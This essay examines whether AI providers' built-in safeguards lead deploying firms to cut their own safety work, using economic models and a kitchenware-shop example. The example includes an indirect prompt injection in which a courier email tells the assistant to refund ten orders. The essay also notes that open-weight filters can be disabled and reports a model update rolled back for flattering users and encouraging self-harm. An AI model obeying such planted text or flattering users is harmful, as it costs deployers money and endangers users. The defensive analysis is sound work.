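# Whether built-in AI safeguards reduce deployers' own safety capacity

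## Who protects an AI application, and what safety capacity means

Most organisations that put a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes text in reply to text) into a product did not train the model themselves. They pay for access to one, or download one, and build around it. A model provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others. A deployer is any organisation that uses a provider's model or builds a product or service on it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that a single Microsoft service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. The paper uses a narrower term, "downstream developer", for an actor that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model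 that someone else developed, while "deployer" also includes firms that use a model without modifying it.

Providers build safeguards into their models and services, including training that makes a model refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of customers' accounts. Deployers can add others, such as limits on access, extra filters, testing, human review, logs and a plan for when something goes wrong. The worry is that built-in safeguards lead deployers to do less of this work, and in time to lose the ability to do it or never acquire it. How far that could go depends partly on which safeguards providers and deployers are each able to put in place.

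### One request through a shop's assistant

An online kitchenware shop might run a customer-service assistant on a hosted model. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and the shop reaches it through an API, a programming interface that accepts a request and returns a reply. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. To check the claim, the assistant has to open the order record and an email from the courier. Somebody has hidden a sentence in that email telling any AI system that reads it to refund the customer's last ten orders. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection.

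The provider's part begins in training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models released for download, illustrates the steps. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the training text, especially hazardous biology. It then trained the models to refuse a range of illicit requests, to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's rules) and to rank instructions by their source, so that a developer's instructions outrank a user's, which outrank text that a tool returns. Such a ranking should make a model ignore the planted sentence. When the shop rents a hosted model, it takes no part in any of these steps.

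When the message arrives, the shop acts first. It can require the customer to log in, limit the length of her message, or replace free text with a menu. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends all three. The shop can also have a small, cheap model screen the message before the main model sees it, as Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* describes. The shop then attaches its system instructions, the standing text that sets what the assistant may discuss and promise.

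The provider's filters also check the request. Google has two layers of them. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, customers cannot switch off the protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. They can adjust the second layer, which covers harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and, in the list in Google's *Safety settings*, jailbreaks. A request about a kettle does not trigger the severe-harm layer. A wrongful refund would not fall under most of the adjustable categories either, since a message granting one is polite and appears ordinary.

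What happens next depends mostly on which records the shop lets the assistant open and which refunds its tool will accept. Anthropic advises deployers to give the model only the access its task needs, so that a successful injection does minimal damage, and to screen the text that tools return with a small classifier before the main model acts on it. If the shop's refund tool works only on the order under discussion and only up to £50, the shop can lose at most £50 in refunds to the planted sentence, however the model responds. If the tool accepts any order and any amount, the shop is relying on the provider's training and on any screening the shop has added.

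A member of staff can review the case before the money goes out. OpenAI recommends human review of outputs wherever possible, especially in high-stakes domains. The deployer can also keep a record. The most basic advice in Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* is to store an identifier with every call to the model, so that the deployer can later find the conversation that went wrong.

The provider, meanwhile, monitors the deployer's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the procedure for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user if the deployer sends a stable, scrambled identifier for each one, but the block works only if the deployer stops that person from opening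 a new account. OpenAI says it currently blocks individual identifiers for risky biology and chemistry, so a refund fraudster is unlikely to be blocked.

If ten refunds do go out, somebody at the shop has to notice, switch off the tool, recover the money and narrow the permission. That is incident response, and the provider can do only a small part of it.

| Protection | Who can supply it for a hosted model | Its bearing on the kettle request |
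|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider only | Makes the model less likely to obey the planted sentence |
| Always-on filters for severe harms | Provider only | None |
| Monitoring across all customers; cutting off access to the model | Provider only | Slight |
| System instructions | Deployer only | State the refund rules |
| Data and tool permissions | Deployer only | Cap the loss |
| Human review of refunds | Deployer only | Catches the odd case before payment |
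| Input and output filters | Either | May catch abuse, seldom a wrong refund |
| Screening of emails and other tool output | Either | May catch the planted sentence |
| Testing | Either: the provider tests the model, the deployer its own product | Finds the weakness before a fraudster does |
| Logging | Either, each for its own part | Lets the shop trace the cause |
| Incident response | Either, each for its own part | The provider can correct the model; the shop recovers the money |

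A provider's safeguard can most directly replace a deployer's where either could supply the protection. Google made such a substitution for its customers when it turned the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing "the model's inherent safety". It advises customers to change the settings only if their application consistently requires it, and a deployer that never changes them runs without those filters. No built-in safeguard can replace the protections that only a deployer can supply, but a deployer may still neglect those protections because it believes the model is safe. Whether a stronger provider safeguard makes the deployer's own effort more or less valuable is a question for the economic models.

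### Fine-tuned models and open weights

A shop that fine-tunes the model takes on the job of retesting what the provider had already tested. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, such as the shop's past conversations with customers. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. They also point out that neither side is well placed to deal with this. The deployer has only partial knowledge of the underlying model and may not realise that it has damaged a safeguard, while the provider cannot foresee every modification.

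When customers fine-tune a model on the provider's own platform, the provider still runs some checks. Microsoft screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set level, then tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI also runs safety checks on fine-tuned models, but according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users.

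Open weights change much more. When a provider publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download the model and run it on machines of their choosing. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable its built-in filters, and that the provider cannot recall copies and generally cannot monitor use. They contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update of the hosted GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month.

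The shop now takes on most of the responsibilities that the table assigns to the provider. The safety training still comes with the weights, though someone can remove it, but the shop or a company it pays to host the model must set up filters and account monitoring. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it warned that developers and enterprises would in some contexts have to add safeguards to replicate the protections in its hosted services. In return, the shop gets more control over the model. Williams and colleagues suggest that a deployer with access to the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of its own modifications than one that fine-tunes through an API.

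Deployers of open-weight models also have limited information. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, as of January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, the document that describes a model to its users, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The figure for safety fields somewhat overstates how informative the cards are, because many safety sections give only a general disclaimer and don't explain how anyone tested the model or which attacks make its safeguards fail. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered, so a deployer cannot infer from a model's popularity that the provider has disclosed what the deployer needs to know.

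### What providers ask of deployers

None of the large providers claims that its built-in safeguards are enough. Google's *Safety guidance* makes the developer, as "application owner", responsible for knowing the application's users and the harms it may cause them. Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* describes safety as a shared responsibility, says the company's features are "not failsafe" and calls committed partners "a second line of defense". Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes every developer responsible for appropriate safeguards on its own deployment, whatever the platform's size.

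The practical requests overlap a good deal. OpenAI asks deployers to filter content with its free moderation service or their own system, to attack their own product before others do, and to give users a way to report problems that a person actually monitors. Google asks for much the same and warns that a deployer will probably have to build test sets for its own application, with human raters, rather than rely on ready-made tests. Anthropic arranges its advice in tiers. The basic tier includes storing call identifiers and warning or suspending repeat offenders. Higher tiers include restricting users to a limited set of prompts and, at the top, having an internal team review flagged prompts.

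Most of this is advice. OpenAI recommends user identifiers but does not require them, and Anthropic offers its tiers as strategies to consider, although a customer whose users break the usage policy can lose access. Legal duties are covered later, among the conditions that prevent displacement. Providers also have an interest in placing responsibility with their customers, so these documents are good evidence of what providers ask but not of what deployers do. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a method for testing the safety of finished applications, warns that such tests might shift the burden of evaluation away from the companies that train the models, when they should complement those companies' own tests.

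### Capacity, effort and risk

A deployer's safety capacity is its ability to find, prevent and handle harm from its own product. It consists of staff, their skills, their tools and the procedures they follow. Microsoft describes AI security in similar terms, as "people, process, and technology", and applies them to the whole cycle from identifying a risk to recovering from an attack. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* gives concrete examples, most of which a firm cannot buy quickly. It asks a deployer to write down who reviews reports, how urgent cases are escalated and who may decide what to do about an offender. It also asks the deployer to make sure that reviewers and on-call staff understand the limits of the automated systems.

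This is why capacity differs from the money a deployer spends in a given year. Past work builds capacity up, and neglect or staff departures reduce it. The kitchen shop might pay an engineer for six months to build a good injection screen, then spend almost nothing on it the next year and keep its capacity intact. Or it might double its budget by subscribing to a monitoring service whose alerts nobody on the staff can interpret. Providers sometimes sell the reduced need for capacity as a benefit. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with its ready-made AI products because doing so minimises the responsibility and expertise they have to supply. This may be sound advice for a small shop, but it also means that the shop may never learn to do the work itself.

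Displacement, which economists call crowding out, happens when a built-in safeguard causes deployers to put less effort into safety themselves than they would have without it. It can happen even at a start-up that has never employed a safety engineer, if it would have hired one without the safeguard. A shop that cuts its safety budget because sales are poor is not an example of displacement.

People in this debate often make three claims together: that deployers' effort falls, that their skill falls, and that total risk rises. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. If the shop retires its filter but keeps the engineer who built it on similar work, its effort can fall without a loss of skill. Total risk can also fall along with effort, as when the shop drops a mediocre filter because the provider has introduced a much better one.

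Some invented figures make the last case exact. Suppose 100 harmful replies a month would reach customers if nobody filtered anything, and the shop's own filter stops 60 of them, which leaves 40. The provider then introduces a filter that stops 90 of the 100, and the shop switches its own off. Ten get through, so customers are safer than before although the shop does less. Had the shop kept its filter, and had that filter still caught 60% of what reached it, only 4 would have got through. The provider's filter could have removed 36 harmful replies and in fact removed 30. The lost share, 6 out of 36 or about 17%, is the offset: the part of a safeguard's benefit that disappears because people respond by taking less care. (Two filters may well miss the same things, in which case the shop gives up less by dropping its own.)

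The result depends on how good the new safeguard is. If the provider's filter stops only 50 of the 100 harmful replies and the shop still drops its own filter, 50 get through, up from 40 before. Keeping both filters would have cut the number to 20. The shop's response therefore added 30 harmful replies, against a possible reduction of 20, an offset of 150%. The shop cut its effort by the same amount in both cases, so a survey of deployers' safety budgets would show no difference between them.

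## Three views of what built-in safeguards do to deployers

In the example of the two filters, the kitchenware shop switched off its own safeguard when the provider introduced a better one. Writers on AI supply chains disagree about how many deployers resemble that shop. Some expect most deployers to cut back, because built-in protection makes their own care less worthwhile. Others doubt that most deployers had anything to cut. A third group thinks providers and deployers guard against such different failures that neither can do the other's work. Few of these writers set out to study displacement, so each view rests partly on arguments made for other purposes.

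### Displacement

The argument begins with money. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop expects ten fraudulent refunds a year at £400 each. A screen for planted instructions would cost £1,500 a year and stop half of them, so it saves £2,000 and the shop buys it. The provider then trains the model to resist such instructions, and the shop expects only four fraudulent refunds. If the screen still stops half, it now saves £800, which is less than it costs, and the shop cancels it. The shop has not become careless. It faces a smaller loss, so care pays less than it did. (A good deal hangs on the word "half". If the screen happened to catch all four of the remaining frauds, it would save £1,600 and still be worth keeping.)

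The shop in this example loses its own money, but often someone else bears the loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. When people use an AI system to make intimate images of someone without her consent, she suffers the psychological and social harm, and the product's development cost does not include it. This explains low effort well, but it does not by itself explain displacement, because a company that ignores harm to strangers would ignore it whether or not the provider had built safeguards into the model. The case for displacement also needs a reason why built-in safeguards would make deployers less accountable, or make them feel less accountable.

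### How responsibility spreads along the chain

The theory of diffused responsibility offers such a reason. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem in 1996 as one of "many hands", and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies it to machine learning. The paper uses an account of blame in which a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it through some fault of her own. When many people contribute parts to a system, the immediate cause of a harm, such as a line of output, may be many steps removed from the bad decision that led to it.

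Ordinary software already has this problem, since separate teams write separate modules and firms borrow one another's code. Machine learning makes it worse. One group may choose the data, another the training method, and a third may monitor the finished model in use. A firm that builds on a pre-trained model adds a component that many other people worked on. The model's makers also designed it for general purposes, while the firm puts it to a particular use. If that mismatch leads to harm, perhaps the makers should have stated the limits of proper use, or perhaps the firm should have checked. Agreed standards of care would help settle the matter, but Cooper and colleagues think they are harder to develop when so many people are involved. They add that developers can blame many errors on the statistical nature of machine learning, which gives everyone in the chain another excuse.

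*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might look in commerce. A provider updates its model, and a new error appears in a product whose maker didn't know about the update and can't reverse it. The maker blames the update, and the provider blames the way the maker integrated the model. The kettle request could end the same way. After ten wrongful refunds, the shop could rightly complain that the model obeyed a sentence in a courier's email, and the provider could rightly reply that nobody should let a customer-service tool refund ten orders at once.

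The argument that built-in safeguards reduce deployers' effort also depends on how firms expect blame to be shared. A firm that expects to share the blame for a failure has less reason to pay for prevention, and a prominent built-in safeguard makes it more plausible that the provider will share it. Each firm then looks after only its own component. For example, the provider tests the model and a shop that uses it tests its own refund form, but nobody tests what happens when a model with access to the form receives a hostile email.

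That last step is the weak one, and Hopkins and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. They point out that firms suffer reputational damage from problems that began elsewhere in the chain, and that some providers disclaim responsibility in contracts the customer cannot negotiate, which leaves the customer with the reputational and regulatory risk. A deployer in that position still suffers these consequences even if it blames its provider. Diffused responsibility therefore explains why victims struggle to obtain redress better than it explains why deployers would take less care. The confusion may also be temporary. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through a chain of reused models as a technical challenge that people can meet, and Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, have started to chart which organisations supply which others, partly to show where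 responsibility lies. Finding out whether people who build AI products treat safety as somebody else's job requires fieldwork, such as the interviews that David Widder and Dawn Nafus conducted.

### Layers that hide one another's failures

The claim about skill comes from a separate source, the study of accidents. Safety researchers have long doubted that the benefits of protective layers simply add together. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that stationing more security forces at American nuclear sites could increase the risks they were there to reduce. One worry about redundancy in general is that a guard who knows others are watching may watch less closely.

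Jens Rasmussen's work on industrial accidents suggests how this could go unnoticed for years. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises his view that people under pressure to save money and effort drift towards the edge of safe operation. Where several defences overlap, a single lapse has no visible effect, so the defences weaken without anyone noticing until a normal variation sets off an accident.

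Without the provider's safeguards, a shop whose refund tool has no upper limit would probably discover the mistake the first time somebody exploited it. An engineer would investigate, set a limit, and know to check for similar mistakes in the next product. If the model's training defeats the first hundred planted sentences, none of this happens, and the shop's clean record becomes an argument against spending money to add a limit. Its staff never learn how to secure an AI tool, rather than learning and then forgetting.

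According to the same summary, Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible and help people develop the skill to work near them. Applied to AI, that would favour safeguards that tell the deployer what they stopped. If a provider blocks an attack and tells the shop about it, the shop can learn much of what it would have learned from a successful attack, without suffering the loss. The argument about skill is therefore strongest against silent safeguards and gives little reason to object to safeguards in general.

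### When mistakes are cheap to undo

The most explicit recent statement of the displacement argument concerns AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as making a payment or sending a document. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) imagine someone who tells an agent to secure a rented flat. The agent pays a holding deposit and then passes the paperwork to the letting agency's own agent, which demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the excessive demand and stops the whole process. This protects the tenant's data, but the tenant loses both the deposit and the flat.

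Bhatia and Neuman want such systems to undo what they can. They borrow a database technique that splits a job into steps and pairs each step with a remedy, such as cancelling a pending charge, that runs automatically if a later step fails. The remedy would be part of the digital token that authorises the agent to act, so it would be passed on when one company's agent hands work to another's.

Although they support this, they warn that it has a side effect. An agent's developer must decide how confident the agent should be of the user's wishes before it acts without asking. If the threshold is high, the agent asks so often that users tire of the questions and approve everything unread, but lowering it leads to more mistakes. If mistakes are reversed automatically, the developer can lower the threshold, offer a smoother product and rely on the undo mechanism to correct the errors. The developer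 benefits, while other parties pay for the computing and infrastructure that constant reversals require and bear the added risk.

Bhatia and Neuman describe this both as moral hazard and as risk compensation, the idea that Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules made famous. The two have different implications. If the undo mechanism restores everything with almost no effort, a lower bar is risk compensation and may be quite sensible, because users answer fewer questions and lose very little. Problems arise when other people are harmed or when no mechanism can reverse a step. Bhatia and Neuman's examples include the forfeited deposit, an email that somebody has already read and a market price that competitors have reacted to.

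How much an undo mechanism helps customers depends on how far the developer relaxes its own checks in response. In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 10 wrong bookings a month, and without an undo mechanism all 10 stand. A mechanism that reverses 90% of wrong bookings would leave 1 standing if the developer changed nothing else. If the developer relaxes its checks and wrong bookings rise to 50, 5 stand. Customers are still better off than before, but relaxing the checks has offset 4 of the possible reduction of 9, or about 44%. Customers would be worse off than with no undo mechanism only if wrong bookings rose above 100 a month.

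Nobody knows which of these cases is realistic. Bhatia and Neuman present the effect as a hypothesis, acknowledge that researchers still dispute it even in safety engineering, where it originated, and say they have not measured it in working systems. To counter it, they propose leaving a permanent mark on an agent's reputation whenever its action has to be reversed, much as aviation programmes record near misses. Their reasoning does not depend on who supplies the undo mechanism, so it applies equally to one built into a model provider's platform.

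### A raised floor

A kitchenware shop with four employees might rent a model and write a page of instructions for it. The shop has no filter of its own and was never going to build one. When the provider makes the model more resistant to planted instructions, the shop's customers get the full safety benefit, because the shop had no safety work to cut back in response.

On this view, most deployers are like the small shop. The people who hold its premises do not themselves draw the conclusion about displacement, so the case has to combine several sources. One premise is that small firms cannot afford much protection. Hopkins and colleagues observe that in computer security generally, large firms are investing in new defences while small ones struggle to find affordable ones. Another premise is that providers have the relevant knowledge. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant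 Thornton Bharat, told the Business Standard in August 2026 that developers are often best placed to understand what their models can do and how they fail, so it is reasonable to expect them to build safeguards. He also saw a tension in letting the same company build a powerful technology and certify its safety. Advocates of secure-by-default software similarly ask vendors to ship products with the protections already on, so that customers need no expertise to benefit. Microsoft likewise advises starting with ready-made AI products because they demand less expertise.

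The remaining premise concerns scale. Tsoy (2026) assumes in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that safety training by the provider benefits every firm that uses the model, while training by one firm benefits only that firm. If a thousand shops each spent £1,500 on a screen, they would spend £1.5 million in total, and a new shop would still have no screen. A provider that spent the same sum once would cover all of them, including the new shop. Cen and colleagues began an automated search of public documents with 36 model providers and found a network of about 9,700 organisations. The network includes chip makers, investors and universities, so it is not a count of deployers, but it suggests how many organisations have some tie to a small group of firms. Cen and colleagues also note that specialisation of this kind generally makes an industry more efficient.

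The arithmetic about scale is hard to dispute. The argument also assumes that deployers would otherwise have built little protection of their own, which none of these writers measured. The incentive problem described in the International AI Safety Report gives this assumption some support, because a deployer whose mistakes mostly hurt other people had little reason to build protections.

Built-in safeguards may be displacing deployers' own safety work even if most deployers have no safeguards of their own today. Suppose a start-up would have hired a safety engineer after an embarrassing incident in its first year, but the provider's safeguards prevented the incident. A survey would correctly record that the firm never invested in safety, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to displace.

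Counting deployers can also mislead because some serve far more customers than others. Suppose 95 of every 100 deployers are small and unprotected, and the other five are large firms with serious safety teams that together serve half of all customers. Then most deployers would indeed have built little, but a cutback at the five large firms would still affect half of all customers. How reassuring the raised-floor argument is therefore depends on how usage is spread across firms, not only on the number of firms.

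Wide use of a shared safeguard also creates a shared risk. Hopkins and colleagues warn that when many firms rely on the same few base models, a flaw in one of them spreads to all the products that use it. A hole in a safeguard that protects thousands of products exposes them all at once. This makes a deployer's own checks more valuable, though it is not an argument against the shared safeguard.

The raised-floor view is best understood as a claim about total risk. Its holders can accept that a shop with four employees will never develop any safety capacity of its own and still argue that built-in safeguards leave its customers better protected.

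### Different jobs

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, that one usually cannot say whether a model is safe without saying where and how somebody is using it. Their central example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is close and that she must open an attachment, as thousands of legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to when it writes the email, so the only way to be certain that it refuses to write phishing emails is to have it refuse to write any emails.

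The general argument is that whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the output, which someone with bad intentions can keep from the model. The model must then either refuse a whole class of ordinary requests or comply and occasionally help a criminal. Better training cannot remove this dilemma because the model lacks the information it would need to tell the two apart. Defences against misuse must therefore be mainly outside the model, where that information is available. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context himself, and to biological weapons, where most of an attacker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general.

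Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful regardless of intent, so a model should refuse to produce them. They first included non-consensual intimate images of adults as well, but withdrew the example after a reader objected that a model cannot tell whether the person depicted has agreed. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that is worthwhile. The correction improves their argument by showing that a built-in safeguard can work without context wherever blanket refusal loses little of value, which is true of nude images but not of emails. They also say their argument is weaker for accidents and for attacks such as prompt injection, the category that includes the kettle request. Models have also changed since early 2024. An assistant that opens files and web pages for its user has more of the context than a chatbot did,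 although an attacker can still choose what to show it.

People who build and assess systems have reached similar conclusions from their own experience. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast two traditions. Traditional safety engineers assess a system in its setting, so for a self-driving car they consider the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the safety of large general-purpose models typically covers questions that don't depend on any one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb or could evade human control. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the software engineer Jeffrey Snover gives the example of a program that looks at a photograph and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The program can do nothing else, however capable the model inside it is, because the engineer who built the program restricted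 its output. The £50 cap on the shop's refund tool works in the same way.

A built-in safeguard can also be too strict because the model's provider doesn't know the deployer's context. Hopkins and colleagues describe a retailer whose chatbot refuses to discuss cleaning products or BB guns because the provider considers the topics unacceptable. Only the retailer can know that its customers ask about these products every day.

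People who hold this view think a provider's built-in safeguards may be useful to the deployer as tools. OpenAI's free moderation service, for instance, assesses a message and leaves the deployer to decide what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that monitoring is technically much easier than training a model to refuse, because an investigator can look back over hundreds of requests from one account. A deployer that kept proper logs could do the same.

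Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or its place of use, and that deciding which belong where takes skill and careful thought. He disagrees with them less than his title suggests, since their essay allowed exceptions. If he is right about the skill required, a deployer with little safety capacity may misjudge which jobs are the provider's and which are its own, and leave undone work that no one else can do.

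### Whether deployers will act, or only should

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows where protection can work. If only the deployer can provide a protection, nobody else will provide it, but it doesn't follow that the deployer will.

Still, the argument does imply that when built-in safeguards and a deployer's own checks deal with different failures, better safeguards give the deployer no financial reason to cut back its checks. The displacement argument started from that financial reason. Suppose that customers cheat the shop eight times a year by claiming that an intact kettle arrived broken. The model cannot see the kettle, but a member of staff who compares each claim with the courier's photograph would catch half of these cases. However well the provider trains the model, there will still be eight false claims, and the comparison will be worth as much as before.

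This holds for a deployer that loses money when it fails and that understands what the model cannot do. The second condition is a problem because deployers may believe that safety is a property of models. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that this belief is pervasive in the AI community, and that it persists because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. This is their observation, and they did not survey anyone. But if deployers share the belief, some will drop or never build protections they still need. That displacement would be a mistake, and more dangerous than the shop's cancelled screen, because the provider's safeguard does not cover the gap.

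The essay calls for "downstream" defences such as email scanners, lists of malicious web addresses and the detection of fake accounts on social media. Mail services and social platforms run these defences, and they need not have deployed the model in question. In the phishing case, the deployer may be the criminal. The essay therefore cannot be read as predicting that companies building on AI models will protect their own customers.

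When Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss the companies that run models, they propose requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet certain standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They connect this with the principle of the least cost avoider, which places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Such a requirement would have little use if hosts could be relied on to do this work unprompted. They also concede that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that no legal tool exists to make developers bear their share.

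Practitioners also talk about what deployers should do. Sachin Panicker is the chief AI officer of Fulcrum Digital, which builds products on models it does not control. He told the Business Standard that companies should build independent oversight into their own AI deployments and not rely entirely on providers' claims about safety. He probably would not give other deployers this advice if they all followed it already.

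### Four questions on which the views part

*Was there effort to displace?* The raised-floor view assumes that most deployers, or at least those that serve most customers, would not have built their own safeguards anyway. Low spending today does not establish this, as the start-up illustrates. A better test would follow similar deployers over time, some with strong built-in safeguards and some with weak ones, and see whether those with weak ones build more of their own as they grow. This would also separate displacement from neglect. If neither group builds any, the more likely explanation is that deployers neglect safety because other people bear the harm.

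Whether the two protections guard against the same failures depends on the failure, even for a single model. A model's training against planted instructions overlaps almost entirely with the shop's screen for them, so the financial argument for displacement has force there, but the training does not overlap at all with the courier's photograph. Many cases lie in between. Tsoy treats the provider's and the firm's training as contributions to the same goal, but assumes that the firm's data helps more per example because it is closer to the firm's task. Deployers' beliefs about the overlap also matter, because deployers act on them.

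*Who bears the losses when safeguards fail?* Tsoy assumes that only deployers do, because it is difficult to hold a provider responsible for what its customers do with a model. Hopkins and colleagues describe contracts that have much the same effect. A deployer that bears the losses may still spend less on care as its model improves, but it has an incentive to keep any protection that is still worth the cost. The outlook is worse when the victims are outsiders, or when, as in Bhatia and Neuman's example, the developer benefits from a shortcut that harms others. A deployer may then rely on a built-in safeguard that is barely adequate, because the losses fall on someone else.

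If deployers' safety skills survive disuse, displacement is easy to reverse. A deployer that dropped its filter can restore it when the provider changes its terms or the provider's safeguard turns out to have a gap. If the skills fade, one year's saving becomes a lasting dependence, and changing provider grows more expensive. Hopkins and colleagues list re-evaluating the new model and retraining staff among the costs of changing provider, and both are harder for a firm whose staff have stopped testing models. Those who think built-in safeguards and deployers do different jobs can reply that deployers get regular practice by doing their own part, but this applies only to deployers who do it. Panicker worries most about an update that changes an agent's behavior without anyone noticing until the agent has acted a few hundred times. To catch the change sooner, someone at the deployer has to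 know how the agent behaved before the update.

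## Economic models of how deployers respond to stronger safeguards

The kitchenware shop cancelled its screen for planted instructions because a better model reduced how much the screen could save. Economists have analysed such choices since the early 1970s, at first with insurance in mind. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) described three ways a person can respond to a possible loss. She can buy insurance, which pays her if the loss occurs. She can also spend money to make the loss smaller, which they called self-insurance, or less likely, which they called self-protection. The shop's £50 cap on refunds is self-insurance, and its screen is self-protection.

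Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance and self-insurance are substitutes. Someone whose policy covers a kitchen fire has less reason to buy a fire extinguisher. But insurance and self-protection can be complements. If the insurer charges less to a householder with better locks, having a policy gives her an extra reason to fit them. Whether insurance creates moral hazard therefore depends largely on whether the price of the policy falls when the customer takes more care.

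A built-in safeguard makes harm less likely without any action by the deployer, whether the deployer is careful or careless, but unlike insurance it pays nothing after the harm. A provider could charge careful deployers less, as an insurer might, but without such a discount deployers get no extra reward for care. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, apply the same framework to people without health insurance and argue that their choice can be understood only by considering their alternatives, including the public safety net. Similarly, a deployer with no safeguards of its own may be neglecting safety or relying on the provider's safeguards.

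### A deployer that makes up the difference

The following example is the author's own, with invented figures, and comes from no published model. A firm runs an assistant that books medical appointments, and each year there is some chance p that the assistant leaks patients' records. With no protection at all, the chance is p₀ = 10%. If x is the amount of built-in protection and y the amount the firm adds, then

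p = p₀ · exp(−(x + y)).

One unit of either kind of protection divides the chance of a leak by about 2.7, and 2.3 units divide it by ten. The firm pays c = $5,000 a year for each unit of y. A leak does damage of L = $1,000,000, of which the firm bears a share s = 0.5 and the patients bear the rest. The firm therefore chooses y to minimise its expected loss plus its spending on protection:

sLp + cy.

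A small addition to y reduces the expected loss at the rate sLp and costs c. The firm keeps adding protection until the two are equal, which happens when

p = c/(sL) = $5,000 / $500,000 = 1%.

This result does not depend on the built-in protection x. When the provider raises x from 0 to 1, the firm can keep the chance of a leak at 1% with one unit less of its own protection, so it buys one unit less and saves $5,000 a year. The patients, who bear the other half of the damage, still expect to lose a total of $5,000 a year. All of the safeguard's benefit goes to the firm as a saving, so the offset is 100%, the size Peltzman claimed for car safety rules.

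This continues until x reaches about 2.3. The firm then has no spending on protection left to cut, so patients get the full benefit of any further improvement by the provider. At x = 3 the chance of a leak is about 0.5%.

Now suppose a second firm bears only 5% of the damage. Its c/(sL) is 10%, which equals the chance of a leak with no protection, so it never invests. Every rise in x therefore makes its patients safer.

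| Built-in protection x | Protection added by the firm that bears 50% | Its chance of a leak | Protection added by the firm that bears 5% | Its chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 1% | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1% | 0 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1% | 0 | 1.4% |
| 2.3 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

The same equation describes both firms, but the first fits the displacement view and the second fits the raised-floor view. Displacement is complete at the first firm, yet its patients never face more risk than the second firm's patients. A fall in deployers' safety spending is partly a sign that they were spending to begin with. The first firm still does less than it should for its patients, since a firm that bore the whole loss would aim for a chance of 0.5%. Laws and contracts largely determine the share s.

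### Smaller and larger offsets

The offset in this example is complete because every unit of the firm's own protection costs the same. Suppose instead that the price of the next unit rises in proportion to how much the firm already has, and reaches $5,000 at y = 2.3. The firm again starts with a 1% chance of a leak. When x goes from 0 to 1, the firm cuts y only to about 1.6, because its remaining protections are cheap enough to be worth keeping. The chance of a leak falls to about 0.7%, compared with about 0.37% if the firm had kept y at 2.3, so the offset is roughly 55%.

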